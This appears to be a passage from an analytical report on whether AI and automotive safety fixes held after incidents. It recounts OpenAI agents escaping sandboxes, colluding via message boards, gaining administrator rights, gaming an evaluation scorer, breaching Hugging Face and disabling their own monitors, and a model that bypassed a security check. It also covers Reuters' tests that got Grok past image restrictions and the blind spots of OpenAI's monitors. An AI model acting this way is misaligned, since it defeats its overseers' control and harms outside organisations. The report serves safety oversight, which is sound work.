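All nine figures show an improvement, which is good evidence that the update helped. The size of the improvement varies widely, partly because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two methods compared it with an earlier GPT-5. The conversations also differed. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it cautioned that the error rates in them don't represent ordinary use. The clinicians rated more than 1,800 replies and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

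The figures for real conversations matter most for recurrence monitoring, and OpenAI gave them only as relative reductions. A 65% cut would leave 7% of replies in these conversations falling short if the August rate was 20%, but 0.7% if it was 2%. Without the August rate, readers can't estimate how many people in distress still received a poor reply in October. OpenAI explained in a footnote that it must accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations, but it published neither the recall nor the precision of its detection system. The figures exclude any conversations the system missed.

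OpenAI tested long conversations, where the original failure occurred, using a new set of difficult cases based on real situations. It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in these conversations.

Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that new safety updates had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide and self-harm. The score before those updates was therefore at most about 67% if OpenAI meant a relative gain, or 50% if it meant percentage points, compared with more than 95% in October. Either the new test was much harder than the October one, or the model had become less safe in the meantime. The first seems more likely, since the new test concentrated on cases where the risk only becomes clear gradually. Comparing the two posts therefore doesn't show whether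 the October improvement lasted.

OpenAI had warned in October that later measurements might not be comparable because its tools were still changing. Its two updates in 2026 gave no rates of distress or unsatisfactory replies to compare with the October figures. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that the company was developing tests that simulate extended conversations, and that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact whom ChatGPT could alert. The May post contained only results from internal tests. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.1, in November 2025, did include tests on both of the new subjects that the company had promised to add for future models, but these are regression tests on prepared conversations, not measurements of real use.

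Independent evidence is consistent with OpenAI's claim that its later models respond better. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London tested several chatbots by posing as a user with symptoms of psychosis. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model tried to slow them down. But the simulated user followed the researchers' idea of how a delusion develops, and conversations with real people may go differently.

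### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school, and then died by suicide. In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection system had flagged the shooter's conversations about gun violence, and staff had reviewed them and banned the account. The Wall Street Journal reported after the attack that employees had also debated whether to alert the police. OpenAI decided against it because the conversations didn't appear to show a credible and imminent plan, its threshold for a referral.

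Banning an account stops a person only if they don't come back with another one, so developers need to monitor whether banned users return. OpenAI had a system for detecting people who do this, but it missed the shooter's second ChatGPT account. In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February, the company said it had found this account only after the shooter's name became public, and that it had passed the information to the police.

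OpenAI also said in the letter that it had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, and that under the new rules it would have referred the account it banned in June. It planned to set up a direct line to Canadian police and to get better at detecting banned users who return, giving priority to those who pose the highest risk. These changes are sensible, but only better detection of returning users addresses how the second account got through, because the other two apply after the company has noticed someone.

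Nobody knows whether a referral in June, or finding the second account earlier, would have prevented the shooting. But the case shows how a company could misread its own records. OpenAI had recorded that a user broke the rules, that staff banned the account, and that the account caused no further trouble. This didn't account for the user's second account. To learn how well bans work, OpenAI would need to estimate how many banned users open another account and how long it takes to find them. It could publish both figures without identifying anyone. A count of returning users would miss those it never finds, so OpenAI would also need to estimate how many there are, perhaps by having staff try to return after test bans.

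In May 2026, OpenAI addressed a related problem, signs of risk that are spread over several conversations. It introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk that a specially trained model writes and ChatGPT can consult in a later conversation. OpenAI reported that the updates improved safe responses by 52% on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, in tests where signs of possible harm to others were spread over several conversations. The company keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Outside evaluators have no access to the notes, but OpenAI's own evaluations gave the notes an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. OpenAI's post doesn't say whether the notes carry over between accounts, so a banned person who opens a new account may start with none.

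### Grok's posts and pictures

Grok answers questions in its own app and replies publicly on the social network X when someone tags its account. In May 2025, those public replies began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when people had asked about something unrelated. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. It promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

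xAI's last promise went further than anything OpenAI offered after the sycophancy episode, because it covered replies that were already public. xAI didn't say how many replies the team would read, what would count as an incident, or whether it would publish the results.

Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks on X, at one point calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, suspended the bot's public text replies and apologised. It attributed the behaviour to an update to code upstream of the bot, separate from the language model. xAI said the update had brought back old instructions, including one telling Grok not to worry about offending people who were politically correct, and had made the bot prone to echo extremist views in the posts it was replying to. xAI removed the old code and published a new system prompt.

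The faulty code was active for 16 hours. xAI wrote that it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate, while users on X were sharing screenshots of them. It is hard to tell whether the monitoring team found the problem or learned of it from the public. Even if the team found it first, the bot kept posting for hours. Such a team can shorten a failure like this one, but the May promise would have led many readers to expect a faster response to public replies praising Hitler.

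The two failures had different immediate causes. In May somebody edited the prompt without permission, and in July an approved update included old instructions. Reviewing edits to the prompt was a reasonable fix for the first failure but did little about the second, because the old instructions reached the bot by another route. Monitoring the bot's replies should help in such cases, since it doesn't require knowing which piece of code produced them.

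The next failure began in late December 2025, when users on X started asking Grok to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in bikinis or less. The bot posted the results publicly. On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Five days later X announced that it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and that these applied to subscribers too.

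Reuters then tested whether the restrictions worked. Nine of its reporters, men and women in the United States and Britain, uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked the Grok chatbot to make the pictures sexualised or humiliating. Their prompts stated that the person shown had not consented. The table shows the results of the two rounds of tests.

| Dates in January 2026 | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
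|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in the first round, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17 of them, they had told it they would use the pictures to degrade the person. Reuters gave the same or similar prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused, so refusing was technically feasible.

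The first round began on the day X announced the broader restriction, so the change may not have reached every user when some of the results were collected. The second round avoided this problem because it took place almost two weeks later. The share was lower in that round, but with so few prompts the difference could be due to chance, and Reuters couldn't determine whether xAI had changed anything between the rounds. The reporters were also trying to make the system fail, so their results show that the restriction was easy to get past in the chatbot but don't measure how often ordinary users did so.

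The fix was only partial. Reuters found that Grok's account on X was posting far fewer sexualised pictures than before. The announcement had concerned that account, but the reporters were using the chatbot, where users could still get such pictures privately. This can be worse for the person in the photograph, who may not learn that the picture exists until someone uses it against them.

xAI didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions. It sent the reply it has sent to many news organisations: "Legacy Media Lies." In May and July 2025 the company had explained what went wrong in some technical detail, so it was capable of giving a fuller answer. Without one, it's unclear whether the chatbot's behaviour was an oversight, a limit of the filter or a decision to restrict only the public account.

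### What the companies published afterwards

The table below sets the five fixes side by side. "Outsiders" includes users, journalists and independent researchers.

| Fix | Monitoring the company promised | Measurement published later | Who first reported that the hazard remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback of GPT-4o, April 2025 | Sycophancy tests before each release | OpenAI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o once, using tests and real replies | Outsiders |
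| Retraining for users in distress, October 2025 | Continued measurement and standard tests for new models | OpenAI published rates from real use once, then test results | Unclear |
| Ban of the Tumbler Ridge account, June 2025 | None announced at the time | None found | OpenAI, after the attack |
| Changes to Grok's prompt controls, May 2025 | A team on duty around the clock | None found | Unclear |
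| Limits on Grok's image editing, January 2026 | None specific to the fix | Reuters tested it twice | Outsiders |

OpenAI has published considerably more than xAI. Of the two, only OpenAI has released figures for how often known failures occurred in real conversations, covering sycophancy and distress. It did not follow up either initial figure with a second one measured the same way. The only measurement in the table that was repeated after the fix, with broadly the same method, came from nine reporters and 98 prompts.

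In two cases, outsiders were the first to report publicly that the hazard remained. This partly reflects which cases become public. If a company detects a returning failure and fixes it within an hour, the failure may never be reported. Public cases therefore overrepresent those where internal monitoring was slow or the company had a different view of what it needed to fix.

OpenAI and xAI may have figures they haven't published. OpenAI's October post describes continued tracking after deployment, and the company may well have weekly estimates of unsatisfactory replies. It has some reasons to be cautious about releasing them. The estimates are uncertain, the definitions change, and lawyers could use any published rate in the lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health that a California court was combining by February 2026. xAI may likewise keep internal records of what its monitoring team finds.

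Changing definitions make results harder to compare over time, but a company can work around this. When OpenAI revises the guides it uses to judge replies, it could apply the old and new versions to the same month of conversations and publish both results. Readers could then see how much of a change came from the model and how much from the new definition, and the October 2025 figures would remain a useful baseline.

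## What did OpenAI and Anthropic learn from repairs to their AI agents in 2026?

The failures in this section happened while company staff were using, training or evaluating AI agents, not in public products. Customers could also use one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the copies that misbehaved were running in an evaluation with fewer safeguards. Monitoring should be easier in such settings than in a public chatbot because the company controls the machines, keeps the logs and can stop an agent at any time. But the damage can still reach outsiders. In July 2026, less than a week after OpenAI repaired the internal service its agents had been misusing, the agents broke into Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share models and datasets.

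### The repair of 5 July

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can reach. Many of the agents in this case were not supposed to have internet access or contact with agents working on other tasks. Starting in May, they got around both restrictions by misusing a shared internal service that supplied them with software packages. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

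| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; an internal team notices an agent using the message board and some of the internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
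| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the shared service, and responders find that agents have gained administrator rights |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI takes the service offline, rebuilds it and closes the route to those rights |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
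| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and informs Hugging Face |

The repair dealt with the intrusion that responders had found. OpenAI removed a credential that many agents shared, blocked the route by which agents had become administrators, and limited the requests they could send to the service. Rebuilding the service also incidentally erased the message board. OpenAI took these sensible steps in about a day, but the fix was partial. Agents could still find ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet through the same service. After 20 July, OpenAI removed the service from this environment.

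A quick check of the fix would probably have been reassuring. On 6 July, after the rebuilt service came online, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. About 35 hours later, an attempt succeeded, and the new message board appeared the same day.

The repair also left two other causes in place, because rebuilding a server doesn't change what a model has learned. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the later activity while agents had the unauthorised message board and internet access. When the company reviewed the records afterwards, it found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had risen sharply over one of the training runs, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour.

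The other cause was the tasks in the evaluation, ExploitGym, which asks an agent to attack a piece of software through a particular weakness. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When evaluations resumed on 7 July, agents that had learned to look for help outside their sandbox again faced many tasks they couldn't solve inside it.

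### Why the earlier warning didn't help

An internal team at OpenAI noticed the message board in late May, and the responders to the 27 June alert recognised that agents were using the shared service to pass messages. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the board or why the communication mattered. They repaired the server, apparently treating the incident as a server compromise.

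OpenAI has only partly explained this. It says that new kinds of agent behaviour don't always fit the traditional categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising them can take people from several specialist teams. In August the company was still developing a framework to define which behaviours staff must escalate, and to whom. The warnings may also have looked harmless because the agents' assigned job was to find security weaknesses, so suspicious network activity could pass for normal work.

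A written description of the failure condition might have helped. If the May observation had become an open incident about agents that message each other and reach the internet without permission, the July responders could have checked their repair against that description as well as against the loss of administrator rights. Somebody would also have had a reason to keep checking after 7 July.

OpenAI has been fairly open about this part of the failure. Its technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, says they should have. Both documents describe the review of what went wrong with escalation as unfinished.

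### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had a type of monitor suited to this hazard. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in text known as a chain of thought, and a second model can read that text and flag signs of cheating or unauthorised access. Before the incident, OpenAI ran such monitors on many of its training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents, but not on the evaluations in which the July attack took place.

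OpenAI had also switched off the filters and standing instructions that restrain the versions of its models that it sells, because an evaluation of a model's full hacking ability would understate that ability if a filter blocked the attempts. This reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads what the agents do. OpenAI was therefore watching its agents least closely where it had asked them to attack software and had removed the usual restraints.

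Ordinary security tools were still monitoring the network, and OpenAI discovered the recurrence when one of them raised an alert on 19 July. This was about eleven and a half days after agents had regained internet access and three days after Hugging Face had announced the breach. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the breach affected its own data. Agents had triggered the alert through activity inside OpenAI's infrastructure that, by the company's account, played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

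The alert didn't stop the agents immediately, either. Less than three hours later, they read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. These included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Responders removed the agents' administrator accounts in the first hours of 20 July, but shutting down every copy of the model took longer. OpenAI reported that workloads using this family of models had stopped by 23 July, but it then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

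OpenAI later built a test of how readily agents compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Agents could become more than a hundred times less likely to do so when they had the instructions and supporting software used in ChatGPT. This is encouraging for customers, although the technical report calls such experiments preliminary. The finding does not apply to research runs that must lack those protections.

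### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at the company over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth an estimated $400,000.

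The investigators confirmed that the hazard had returned on a large scale. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had found it and posted over a thousand messages. About 1,200 agents had used it by 13 July, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers at OpenAI told METR that these models had tended to improvise several kinds of message board since at least May. This suggests that closing one board, or one way of making them, was unlikely to be enough.

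METR and OpenAI describe the agents' motives somewhat differently. OpenAI stresses in its technical report that agents were looking for solutions online. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly aimed at learning how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, not at stealing answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they could pass only by fooling the scorer. If METR is right, removing impossible tasks would reduce the motive more than hiding the answers better would.

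The investigation could not check whether OpenAI's repairs worked. It focused on 7 to 13 July, and its terms excluded the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI set the dates. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims, so the account of who knew what in May and June comes from OpenAI alone.

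The transcripts were too long for METR's three investigators to read, so the team relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the team sometimes took a while to notice, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it. METR's counts of agents and messages are probably sound, because it traced a random sample of messages back to the transcripts, but its descriptions of what the agents under investigation were thinking deserve more caution.

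### A model that OpenAI paused and returned

OpenAI responded differently to another model that spring. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) appeared on 20 July, the day the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. It describes a general-purpose model that can work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group of staff used the model under monitoring.

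The model soon did things that the existing tests had not predicted. It published results on a public website after its user had told it to share them only in the company's internal chat. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and, when a security check blocked it, found a way around. Earlier models had usually given up at such obstacles, so OpenAI had not needed to test for this degree of persistence.

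OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it. Engineers turned the incidents into new tests. They found that the model followed instructions less reliably the longer it worked, and trained it to remember them. They also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of an agent's actions, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result the user would never approve. The monitor can pause a session and ask the user to review it. OpenAI also gave users a better view of what the agent had done.

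OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more misaligned actions" and that everything they missed was of low severity. The text of the post doesn't give a percentage or the number of tasks, so readers can't work out the monitor's recall. Rerunning the tasks was also a less controlled test than replaying a recording, because the model acted afresh each time and did not always attempt the same thing. A run without incident could mean that the safeguards had worked or that the model had happened not to misbehave.

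The description of what the monitor missed is more informative. In one case, the agent started a session with looser permissions than it needed. In another, it explored other machines without good reason and tried and failed to get into some belonging to other employees. In a third, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI may be right that little harm resulted, but that is partly because two of the attempts failed, and a monitor that misses a failed attempt could also miss a successful one.

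OpenAI restored limited access to the model and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since. This fully counts as recurrence monitoring, though it covered a short period and few users. The model was probably back in use by late June or early July, around when other OpenAI agents were misusing the shared service in evaluations that no such monitor covered. OpenAI responded well to an unexpected failure, but applied that response to only one model in one setting.

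### The September incident

After July, OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring whenever its more capable models could use tools in training or evaluation. It connected the monitors to a system that pages staff at any hour. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that the model sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. According to Business Today, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

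Detection had therefore improved much since July, but stopping the agent went less well. The training run should have halted automatically but didn't, and Doan reports that more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI gives the violation of a critical security boundary as an example of its most severe class of alert. If this alert belonged in that class, staff should have paused the run well over an hour before it stopped.

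The queries seem to have been harmless, but an agent attacking another company could do a lot of harm in two hours. A similar delay occurred on 19 July, when agents kept gaining access for several hours after the alert. OpenAI had evidently improved its ability to detect breaches more than its ability to stop the agents. A company can test both together by simulating a breach without warning the on-call staff, then timing how long the run takes to end.

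After a security incident, OpenAI paused training with tool use on its most capable models and said it would never resume training the model involved. It called the incident the first of its kind since July. That claim is hard to assess because the company was still discovering older incidents. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, asked whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a quick patch and restart training as soon as possible.

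### The replay test

On 29 October OpenAI published the results of a test that replayed the July incident to its current monitors. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, which in the original incident would have been more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company as saying it believes staff would have had time to interrupt the agents. This seems reasonable, because even if stopping the run had taken as long as it did in September, OpenAI would have stopped it more than a day before the breach.

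But OpenAI had improved the monitor using the same incident. In August it wrote that it had specifically raised the monitor's recall for the types of behaviour seen in July, with the benefit of hindsight. Its engineers knew what the agents had written in their reasoning, what they had tried to reach and how they had referred to one another. A monitor adjusted to recognise those signs will do well on a recording of that incident. Agents in a new incident may pursue a different aim, describe it in other words or reveal less of it in their written reasoning, so the monitor will probably perform worse on them.

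The test also leaves out part of the recurrence, because OpenAI counted from the escape from the sandbox. If "more than 30 hours" means only slightly more, that escape happened on 9 July at the earliest, over a day after agents had regained internet access and restarted the message board. The published result therefore doesn't show whether the new monitors would have caught the failure when it first returned on 8 July, when an alert would have told OpenAI that its repair had not held. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that nobody outside the company had published a validation of the replay.

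The September incident is better evidence in one respect, because it was new and the monitor caught it quickly. But it was fairly similar to the July incident, since both involved unauthorised internet access. And one caught breach, like one passed test, doesn't show how many others the monitor would miss.

OpenAI could learn more by setting aside some of the many incidents found in its review of past activity. Engineers could adjust the monitor using part of that collection, then replay the rest without having looked at them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the October post that reported the replay, also describes simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic. The audits are especially valuable because they can reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate.

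### Gaps in coverage

By late October, OpenAI was monitoring all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced public model. It also monitored all internal use of its coding agents. It monitored most workloads for other models that it judged more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, a group that presumably includes GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack. "Most" could mean 95% or 60%, and the July failure happened in a kind of work that OpenAI had not been monitoring.

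For some activity, small classifiers first screen signals from inside the model and pass suspicious cases to a more thorough reviewer. OpenAI was still assessing whether these classifiers can recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. This makes it possible to estimate what the classifiers miss. If the reviewer found 10 real problems in that sample, there would be about 200 in all the unflagged activity, including about 190 that the reviewer never saw.

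The most advanced training runs skip the screening and go directly to the reviewer, which checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI was moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. Until that change is complete, an agent may work for more than 30 minutes during a long turn before the reviewer checks it.

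Agents can also reduce monitoring coverage. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, two of OpenAI's agents disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs in early October, and the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic had similar failures. Axios reported in August that both Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models, one of them internal, had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The public therefore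 learned of the earliest case about three months or more after it happened.

Correcting the configuration after such a failure fixes only that evaluation. Staff set up new evaluations all the time and could make the same kind of mistake in any of them. OpenAI's September incident also began with a configuration error, two months after the company had started to strengthen its defences. To monitor for recurrence, a company would need to check every new environment for outside connections before an agent enters it and again while the agent is working.

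Anthropic described a broader response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August. It had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Agents can't fail while the work is paused, so evidence that a fix works has to come from the period after it resumes.

Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. This doesn't necessarily mean the August measures had failed, because companies often discover old incidents once they search their records, as OpenAI did. The date of the incident therefore matters more than the date of the announcement.

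METR has collected 44 cases of misbehaviour by the large AI companies' agents, including escapes from test environments, invented results and actions users didn't want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. We can't calculate a rate of misbehaviour from this count, because nobody knows how many other incidents went unnoticed or how many agent runs the companies carried out.

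### How OpenAI ended its pause

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It announced this on 23 October and gave red-teaming as its main evidence. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across boundaries that should have kept them apart.

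Both hazards that OpenAI's staff had noticed in May were thus still possible after the repairs of July and August. The company then fixed the weaknesses its agents had found, tightened network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The agents' search for weaknesses was a much more demanding check than a few failed connection attempts the day after a rebuild, and it gives some reason to think that a repeat of July had become less likely. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also describes new offline training environments, which should remove some routes to the internet instead of blocking them individually.

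OpenAI said only that the exercise had found no way for agents to get online that was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors. Agents might still find a difficult route, or use an easy one that the monitors could see. The case for resuming training therefore depended on the monitors working and on staff being able to stop a run promptly, which they had failed to do in September.

Outside evidence on the monitors was mixed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two organisations had not verified the patches.

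In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as a new way to track and stop AI workloads. This may be the tool the company promised in August for identifying and halting evaluations across the whole organisation. Such a tool would address the weakness shown by the model version that kept running until 29 July and the run in September that nobody stopped for two hours.

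Containment and monitoring limit what an agent can do, but they don't remove its tendency to cheat. OpenAI also planned to train its models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents they can't verify. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that the company equates suppressing the symptoms of misalignment with reducing the misalignment itself. An agent could learn not to use message boards and still look for other ways to cheat on an impossible task.

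OpenAI can test this. Its *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists monitoring during training and internal use among the company's methods. The company has already measured how often agents probed their surroundings and passed data to one another during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack. It could repeat those measurements on the runs since 1 October, using the same definitions, and publish both sets of rates.

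## What happens when someone outside the company checks the fix?

METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's agents at the company's invitation, but the terms of their review did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes. In other cases, outsiders have checked the fix. A US regulator asked Tesla whether a recall had worked, and a school district's cameras filmed driverless taxis passing its buses after a software update. Researchers repeated a public audit of face analysis software, government institutes retested safeguards at OpenAI, and a court supervised a change to Meta's advertising system. These outsiders had access to very different data, and only some could make the company act again.

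### The Autopilot recall

In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect has to recall the vehicles and offer a remedy, which for software is usually an over-the-air update. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can then open a recall query, an investigation into whether the recall was adequate. The agency looks for failures in vehicles that already have the remedy, may test some of those vehicles itself, and requires the manufacturer to answer questions.

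Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. NHTSA's earlier investigation found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a role. In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its models with Autopilot, accepting that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

NHTSA opened its recall query on 25 April 2024. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the query covered an estimated 2,031,220 vehicles, and the agency already knew of 20 crashes after the remedy. NHTSA closed the original investigation at the same time, so any further official check of the defect depended on the query.

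NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, describes the five parts of the company's remedy. One was an optional setting that lets the driver switch on Autopilot with a single pull of a lever. With this setting, accidentally overriding the steering also turns off cruise control, and the car slows noticeably. Tesla also made its attention checks stricter near traffic lights and similar controls away from highways, and increased driver monitoring just after Autopilot comes on. Drivers who repeatedly failed the checks lost Autopilot for a week. On two models, Tesla enlarged the warnings and moved them higher on the screen.

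NHTSA sorted the 20 crashes into the same three types it had found in the original investigation.

| Type of crash | Crashes in cars with the remedy |
|---|---|
| The car hits a vehicle, object or person in its path | 9 |
| The car loses grip and slides or spins | 6 |
| The driver overrides the steering by accident and cruise control stays on | 5 |

The single-pull setting addresses the last type, but it was off by default in cars that received the remedy as an update. Owners had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. It isn't clear whether the drivers in those five crashes had turned it on. Philip Koopman, an automated-driving safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" there was much analysis showing the remedy would improve safety.

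NHTSA also tested the attention warnings at its own research centre. With the camera that watches the driver covered, its engineers found no difference between the old and new software in how the warnings began. This was a preliminary test of one condition, but it matters because a covered camera can't show whether the driver is looking at the road.

Two other findings concern changes Tesla made after the recall. Tesla adjusted the sensitivity of the extra checks that follow when a driver switches Autopilot on, and NHTSA asked why and with what effect. Such a change could weaken a remedy that had worked at first. Tesla also released updates outside the recall to reduce crashes on wet roads and high-speed collisions in turning lanes. NHTSA had raised the conditions behind both kinds of crash with Tesla before the recall, and asked why the recall didn't include the updates. Six of the 20 crashes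 involved a loss of grip, which none of the five parts of the remedy directly addressed.

Judging whether the remedy made driving safer requires mileage as well as the count of 20 crashes. If cars with the remedy had driven 200 million miles on Autopilot, the rate would be one crash per 10 million miles. At 400 million miles, it would be half that. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage on Autopilot, separately for cars with and without the remedy. It also asked for monthly mileage back to January 2021 and the actual fall in crashes after each update outside the recall.

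The earlier mileage matters because few cars stayed without the remedy for long. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 cars as remedied in Tesla's first report, about 90% of the total, and 2,007,492 by the end of 2025, almost 99%. Within months, the cars still without the remedy were a small group whose owners may have driven differently from other owners. The quarterly reports are the regular public record of the recall, but they count only remedied cars, not later crashes, so their figures would be the same even if the remedy did nothing.

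It is unclear whether the query is still open. No announcement has come to light that NHTSA has closed it or upgraded it to a more advanced investigation. The agency asked the right questions within five months of the recall, but the public still doesn't have the mileage the agency requested or a conclusion.

A separate investigation covers crashes involving Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver assistance, where glare, fog or dust may have reduced visibility. Tesla had updated the software to address this problem. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that the update might have prevented only three of nine crashes under review, which would make it a partial fix. This estimate resembles a replay test, but it is less certain because nobody can know exactly what the car or driver would have done differently.

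### Waymo and Austin's school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In 2025 a Waymo taxi in Georgia failed to stop properly for such a bus, and NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened a preliminary investigation on 17 October.

The Georgia case led the Austin Independent School District in Texas to check its own bus camera video. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* quotes Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, as saying that bus drivers had not reported any Waymo violations. The district therefore had evidence of a repeated failure for weeks before anyone looked for it.

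The table below shows the district's running total for the school year, which began in August.

| Date | Event | Violations recorded so far |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | Waymo assures the district that software updates are in place | 14 |
| 17 November | Waymo updates its software | Not published |
| 20 November | The district asks Waymo to stop operating around school hours | 19 |
| 1 December | A Waymo taxi passes another stopped bus | 20 |
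| 10 December | Waymo notifies NHTSA of a recall | 20 |
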